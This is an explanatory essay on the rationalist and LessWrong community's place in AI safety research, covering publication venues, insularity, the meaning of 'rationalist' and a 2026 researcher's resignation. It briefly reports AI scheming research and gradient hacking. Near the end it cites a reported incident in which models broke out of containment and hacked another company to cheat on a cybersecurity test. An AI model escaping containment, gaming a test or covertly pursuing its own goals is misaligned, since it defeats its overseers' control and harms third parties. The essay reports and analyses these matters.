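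| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | Sergey Levine (55) | Preprints |
| AI governance | Managing the transition to advanced AI | 383 | Daniel Kokotajlo (21) | Forum |

If the community was an incubator, it was mainly one for theory, which mostly appeared on the forum, while applied work mostly appeared as preprints. Kirchner and colleagues also found that the field began with the foundations cluster. A few people dominated that cluster, and Armstrong alone wrote about one in six of its items. In agent alignment, the four most prolific authors, Levine, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Russell, were all Berkeley professors.

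The raw totals give three forum posts for every preprint, but that ratio overstates the forum's share of the research. A post can be a short note by one person, while some of the preprints had more than 60 authors. The collection also missed many recent preprints. Kirchner and colleagues noticed that their count of preprints fell sharply after 2019, so they trained a classifier to search for more and found that relevant preprints had been increasing as fast as forum posts. They report growth from fewer than 20 items a year in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022, but part of that rise came from the forum itself, which did not exist until 2018. They also acknowledge that the number of clusters was partly a matter of judgement.

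Peer-reviewed conferences have since become a large outlet for safety research. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords and then a language model. They found 2,874 that dealt with safety rather than AI ethics, which studies present harms such as bias. That is more than the number of forum posts in Kirchner's collection, though the periods differ and the keyword "safety" also picks up much work on reliability that LessWrong did not influence.

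### How closed the wider community is

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the people behind this work. They asked how the community sustains itself through its social life, its ideas and its organisations, and they examined four sites:

- web forums and career advice
- AI forecasting
- AI safety research
- prize competitions

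They concluded that groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Recruitment and research reinforce each other. A student might join a campus group, read *Superintelligence*, take a job at an AI company and then read safety papers on the same forums that first drew them in. Members also work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community is heard regularly in public debate.

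Shazeda Ahmed described how the work began in an interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. In 2022 she and four colleagues at Princeton set out to learn who did AI safety work. They started with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-making body tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The fund dissolved when the exchange went bankrupt later that year. Because it supported effective altruist and longtermist causes, anyone who begins with its grants will find people with ideas and contacts in common, and may miss safety researchers outside those circles.

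Ahmed is also an open critic. In the interview she called the public release of ChatGPT "a marketing stunt". The study appeared in a special issue whose editors, according to *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), argued that a small group of industrialists constrains what computer scientists can publish. These views don't make the finding wrong, and Transformer's reporters heard much the same from people inside the field. But the study covers a much wider group than the rationalists, so it is weak evidence about the Alignment Forum.

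Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel groups such as AI ethics in depth, so their study doesn't show whether AI safety is unusually closed. By Roytburg and Miller's figures, safety researchers collaborate mostly with one another, but only slightly more than ethics researchers do. Among authors with at least two papers, 73.5% of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher were with other safety researchers. The equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%.

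### Posts and peer review

The forum's founders wanted faster peer review, and posting there is quicker than publishing at a conference. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months, which he considers a very long time in this field. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people who expect general AI within two years may feel they have no time to write papers. Conference reviewers work unpaid, and so many now use ChatGPT to do their reviews that ICML, a major machine learning conference, has condemned the practice in its ethics policy. Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI said that people have usually seen a big paper on Twitter by the time it reaches a conference. In practice, the alternative to a forum post is often a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

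A forum thread also has an advantage over ordinary refereeing, because anyone can read the objections alongside the claim, while many journals keep their referees' reports private. Under Hubinger's post on gradient hacking, for example, one reader explained why part of the argument seemed to fail, and another, who worked with Hubinger, said that the post gave too little detail and could cause confusion.

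Critics worry mainly that the people who raise objections on the forum already work together. In a 2023 LessWrong post, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, described the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding machine learning venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to write them. None of these reasons is an argument that forum review is better, and the first is close to what the critics worry about.

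Transformer gives examples of the problems this can cause. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's inner workings, keep reinventing published methods because they do not engage with mainstream academic venues. Another group of researchers reviewed work on scheming, where an AI covertly pursues its own goals, and warned that most papers reporting such behaviour came from a small set of overlapping authors who already expected powerful AI soon. They compared this with research on ape language fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into what the animals did. The criticism is hard to dismiss as hostility from outside, since Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funds much of the field.

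Sending everything to conferences would not fix this. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers, none of them forum posts. Nine discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With a sample this small, the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as about 28%, and Navaie scored the papers alone. Still, the result suggests that alignment research more often lacks a second team trying to prove the first wrong than it lacks peer review.

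Navaie proposes eight principles, among them open data, full reporting of failed results and adversarial testing, and would apply them more strictly as more depends on a claim. Someone exploring an early idea would only have to label conjecture, record uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. A researcher who claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk would need independent replication or adversarial testing, and a company that relied on such a claim to release a model would have to meet nearly every requirement. Nobody has yet tested whether the scheme improves research, and Navaie admits that a laboratory adopting it alone would take on burdens that its competitors avoid.

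The scale suits the forum well. Peer review would add little to a post like Hubinger's, which describes a possible problem for readers to criticise, but a post that reassures people about a system already in use needs far more checking than a comment thread can provide. The organisers of a planned peer-reviewed journal for the field accept part of the criticism. In *An Alignment Journal*, they call peer review in alignment research "particularly fragmented" and blame poor incentives for reviewers.

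Good reviewers will become more valuable as AI agents do more alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch, partly because developers train the agents to produce work that people approve of. They also expect the agents to make mistakes unlike human ones and to produce so much research that people will struggle to see which results depend on the same faulty assumption.

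## How "rationalist" came to suggest AI doom, and who refuses the label

People use the word "rationalist" in at least four ways:

- In philosophy, a rationalist holds that reason can give knowledge of the world without help from the senses. Descartes, Spinoza and Leibniz are the usual examples.
- In ordinary speech, a rationalist is anyone who tries to follow reason and evidence.
- A rationalist can be a member of the community around LessWrong.
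- In recent arguments about AI, the word often suggests someone who expects AI to kill everyone.

The rationalist community has little in common with the philosophers called rationalists, since its essays teach people to change their minds when new evidence comes in. In *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, Josh Marshall, who founded and edits the American political news site Talking Points Memo, called the community's claim to the name a "rough day for Descartes" and wondered how its members had secured exclusive rights to it.

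The ordinary sense causes more trouble, because hardly anyone wants to oppose reasoning well. Effective altruists debating whether to distance themselves from the community sometimes write "Rationality" for the community and "rationality" for the habit of reasoning well. One of them worried that people would drop the habit along with the community. For example, a conference organiser might turn down a talk on prediction markets because the subject sounded rationalist.

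### From a community to a conclusion

LessWrong opened with a ban on discussing AI, and for years AI was one subject among many there. The wider public first met the community's fears in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the book took those fears from rationalist blogs to the New York Times bestseller list and was part of the reason for founding OpenAI. People who read only the book got the argument about AI without the community's essays on probability and bias. From 2018, LessWrong also carried everything on the Alignment Forum, so a visitor looking for advice on clear thinking would find a steady supply of technical writing on how AI might go wrong.

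Yudkowsky then took his case to the public. On 1 April 2022 he wrote in a LessWrong post about a "Death With Dignity" strategy that humanity was not going to solve alignment. The date made some readers wonder whether he was joking, but his later statements were just as bleak. In 2023 he wrote in *TIME* that he expected everyone on Earth to die if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026, and Soares spoke at a protest against the AI race in San Francisco the next month. Transformer describes this as a sharp turn by people who had for decades treated persuading the public as a distraction.

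It also nearly reversed his original plan for LessWrong, which was to teach people to reason before recruiting them. The TIME article gave its readers the conclusion straight away. One of them was John Sherman, a television producer from Baltimore who says he had known nothing about AI. He came to share Yudkowsky's fear without going through LessWrong, and now runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction. He complains that many people in AI safety won't talk about jobs or data centres to get the public to listen.

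Journalists also link the word "rationalist" to fear of AI. Magzter's *Silicon Valleys Obsession with the AI Apocalypse*, a Bloomberg Businessweek article, introduces Yudkowsky as intellectual godfather to people who call themselves rationalists, and gives his belief that AI could destroy humanity as the reason. The article adds that they try to keep their thinking unbiased. But a reporter on an AI story has little reason to quote a rationalist who is mainly interested in memory techniques, so most people hear the word only when someone is predicting disaster. This probably changed the word's meaning as much as anything rationalists came to believe.

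### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and announced it on the social network X. He had worked for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the competitive pressure they were under, not fake, and said that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

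Evan Hubinger, who named gradient hacking on the Alignment Forum in 2019 and now leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the following evening. Giving the Wall Street Journal the story in advance had helped it spread. Fortune (2026) counted at least four occasions since 2023 when more senior people had made much the same argument. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 reached a small fraction of Coxon's audience. Gizmodo called Coxon an "AI Doomlord" in a headline, and the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz described his intervention as "sanctimonious doomer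 posting".

Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that "the word doom is kind of silly". In a TIME interview, reprinted in The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he called the label "doomer" "kind of insane" because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed a 2023 statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

He also had less to gain than most people who leave with a warning. He told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months, two months short of his shares vesting. He still had his OpenAI shares, however. His complaint was about what the race would make companies do, and he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors.

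Within days the discussion had turned to Coxon's background. *Jacob Coxon* (Florou, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal profile of him. He read *Superintelligence* at school, and in 2016 he watched DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading player of the board game Go. He studied mathematics at Cambridge, graduated in 2020, the year OpenAI presented GPT-3, and spent time close to Britain's rationalist community after university. Marshall concluded from the same profile that Coxon spent his "formative years" in London's rationalist subculture. That claim is stronger than Florou's summary supports, because Coxon had read the argument for AI risk in *Superintelligence* before he encountered the community.

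The harshest account came from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build general intelligence and was once SIAI's director of research. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he argues that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" before he joined the industry. On this view, Coxon went in to change the companies from within and then picked his moment to leave, and his fear did not come from what he saw at work. Goertzel accepts that the fear seems heartfelt.

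Much of this rests on a fellowship at a London college of political technology and a scholarship from a foundation that funds effective altruism. The Axios and TIME interviews mention neither, and Goertzel himself calls the exact sum of the scholarship "online gossip". Coxon's comments to TIME also fit badly with a plan to infiltrate the industry. He said he definitely regretted his work on the technology and that it had taken him time to absorb emotionally how badly things might go. Pretraining makes models more capable, so it would have been an odd job for someone who wanted to slow AI development.

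Lambert, who argues against a fast takeoff because of friction in AI research, disagrees with Coxon about extinction but still thinks he acted in good faith. He considers the attacks on Coxon's online accounts and personal history useless, and he attributes the publicity to "opportunistic media coordination" that went further than anyone involved expected. He agrees with Goertzel that something distorts these forecasts, but he thinks it comes from the workplace. He says his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic commonly agree that people at those companies, especially Anthropic, operate with "a religious energy". Coxon gave an example when he told the Wall Street Journal, in the report carried by To Vima, that many colleagues now use words like "crunchtime" and "endgame". If Lambert is right, looking into someone's student friendships is a poor way to find the bias, since a colleague with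 no rationalist past would pick it up too.

### Who keeps a distance, and why

People who publicly distance themselves from the "rationalist" label give several different reasons, only some of which concern AI risk. A researcher who never mentions the word has not refused it, and Coxon objected to "doom" and "doomer" rather than to "rationalist".

One reason is recruitment. People who bring newcomers into alignment disagree about whether to send them to LessWrong. One field-builder, who emails reading suggestions to researchers, very rarely includes the section on rationalists, and only after raising the subject in person and getting a good reaction. The field-builder wants to leave room for people who would rather work in universities or companies, away from the rationalist scene. Those who would enjoy LessWrong tend to find it anyway once they start searching. Another LessWrong user replied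 that if just mentioning the site puts people off, somebody should fix that, though this reaction might also keep the community from being diluted.

The worry about putting people off has some basis. David Krueger, the Montreal professor who collected researchers' reasons for avoiding academic venues, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered people focused on existential risk "very fringe". Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to what people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger has also written on LessWrong about the claims that put academics off, including that AIs will be "rational agents" and that an AI might base its decisions on what other, imagined AIs would do. He wrote that when established researchers read such claims stated confidently and with little support, they conclude that LessWrong's users are at the peak of "mount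 stupid", where people know least and feel most certain. Krueger was reporting his colleagues' opinion, so his post is evidence of LessWrong's academic standing but not of which name he would accept for himself.

Some alignment researchers object to what they see as dismissiveness towards mainstream ideas in parts of the rationalist world. One participant in an online argument thought it was getting worse as the community's share of influence shrank. The reply was that most of the field ignores problems that would defeat its plans. On this view, studying an AI through its individual artificial neurons is like trying to learn arithmetic from a calculator's transistors, because it looks at the wrong level. Both sides take the danger seriously but disagree about which research could help, and a researcher who prefers experiments on neural networks might avoid the label "rationalist" for that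 reason alone.

Others dislike the culture. One effective altruist complained that rationalists are often not very rational in practice and are too open to racism and sexism. Another said that effective altruism got its habits of thought from scientific scepticism, the tradition of testing claims about the paranormal, and does not need LessWrong. Several people who remembered the early days disputed his history, and Will MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, has named LessWrong as one of the three movements that formed it.

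Insiders make milder versions of the same complaint about AI safety as a whole. Seventeen prominent experts answered a survey around 2024 about the field's mistakes, and Transformer reports that their biggest complaints were "overly theoretical argumentation" and "being too insular". Daniel Filan, a METR researcher, compared the field to a world in which people very concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

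Finally, some people reject the views they associate with the name. Lambert considers extinction too unlikely to discuss, although he thinks AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological threats are worth discussing. Goertzel objects to the underlying theory, which he traces to two of Bostrom's ideas. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent machine could have any goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal, pursued hard enough, leads an agent to seize resources and remove obstacles. Together, these ideas make superintelligence look dangerous by default. Goertzel calls the resulting outlook "unpleasantly weird".

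Other people have come to accept the label. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI for about two years, had known the rationalists since their Overcoming Bias days but hadn't considered himself one. In 2025 he published a blog post called "Guess I'm A Rationalist Now".

### An unworried insider and worried outsiders

Robin Hanson has been part of the rationalist community's arguments from the start, yet he puts the chance of AI doom below 1%. This makes it hard to define a "rationalist" as someone who expects AI to kill everyone.

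Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, by contrast, take the risk of extinction from AI seriously but built their reputations in university research unconnected to LessWrong. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. In 2023 Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and both men signed the statement on extinction that Coxon cited. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, thinks such fears are misplaced, so experts in neural networks also disagree about the risk.

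A few well-known people can show that the third and fourth senses of the word don't always apply to the same person, but they can't show how often that happens. The two senses are still linked, since LessWrong members are far more likely than people picked at random to have read the case for AI risk, and the community's best-known writer is also its best-known pessimist. Someone who learns that a stranger is a rationalist therefore has reason to guess that the stranger worries about AI risk, though the guess could be wrong.

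### Does it matter where a warning comes from?

Marshall finds the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now) absurd, and it gives him "a lot of pause" that so many people who fear AI belong to these groups. But he also says that nobody can conclude from the absurdity of these ideas that "AI is fine". He is right, because an argument can be sound whoever makes it. The argument also predates the community, as the warnings from Turing and Good show.

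The origin of an opinion matters when people rely on the number of those who share it. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the odds are 9 to 1 against a danger, and that an expert is three times as likely to raise the alarm if the danger is real as if it is not. One warning changes the odds to 3 to 1 against, a probability of 25%. Five experts who reached their warnings independently would each triple the odds, bringing them to 27 to 1 in favour, or about 96%. If the other four simply adopted the first expert's opinion, the probability stays at 25%.

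Real groups fall somewhere in between. Suppose n people make estimates with errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. Their average is about as reliable as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. A hundred people therefore count for about two if r is 0.5, and about nine if r is 0.1. Nobody knows the true value for AI researchers, but r is unlikely to be near zero among people who read the same book at school and the same forum at work.

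Coxon had read Bostrom as a teenager, which makes him a less independent witness than a pretraining researcher who had never heard of AI risk and became frightened by what he saw, even if every word of his resignation was sincere. When he defended himself against the word "doomer", he pointed to the heads of the AI companies, but according to Transformer the "doomer" canon also inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. Altman's signature is therefore weaker independent support than it seems. Hinton's and Bengio's signatures add more, though by 2023 the arguments had circulated for so long that nobody in the field could have come to them entirely fresh.

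A shared origin can also count in a group's favour. Lambert, who thinks the insiders are wrong about self-improvement, says that many of them bet on AI's progress earlier than anyone else and "have been right again and again". He doesn't think this makes them right about what comes next. A record of predicting what AI will be able to do is weaker evidence about whether people will lose control of it, but it is still a reason to hear them out. Doubters also have shared influences. An investor in AI companies who dismisses the danger may have taken that opinion from other investors, and also has money at stake.

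The discount matters least where outsiders can check the evidence. Coxon told TIME he was alarmed partly by an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of the systems meant to contain them and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. What Coxon read at school has no bearing on whether that happened. Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, however, is a personal estimate, and anyone who adopts it is trusting his judgement.
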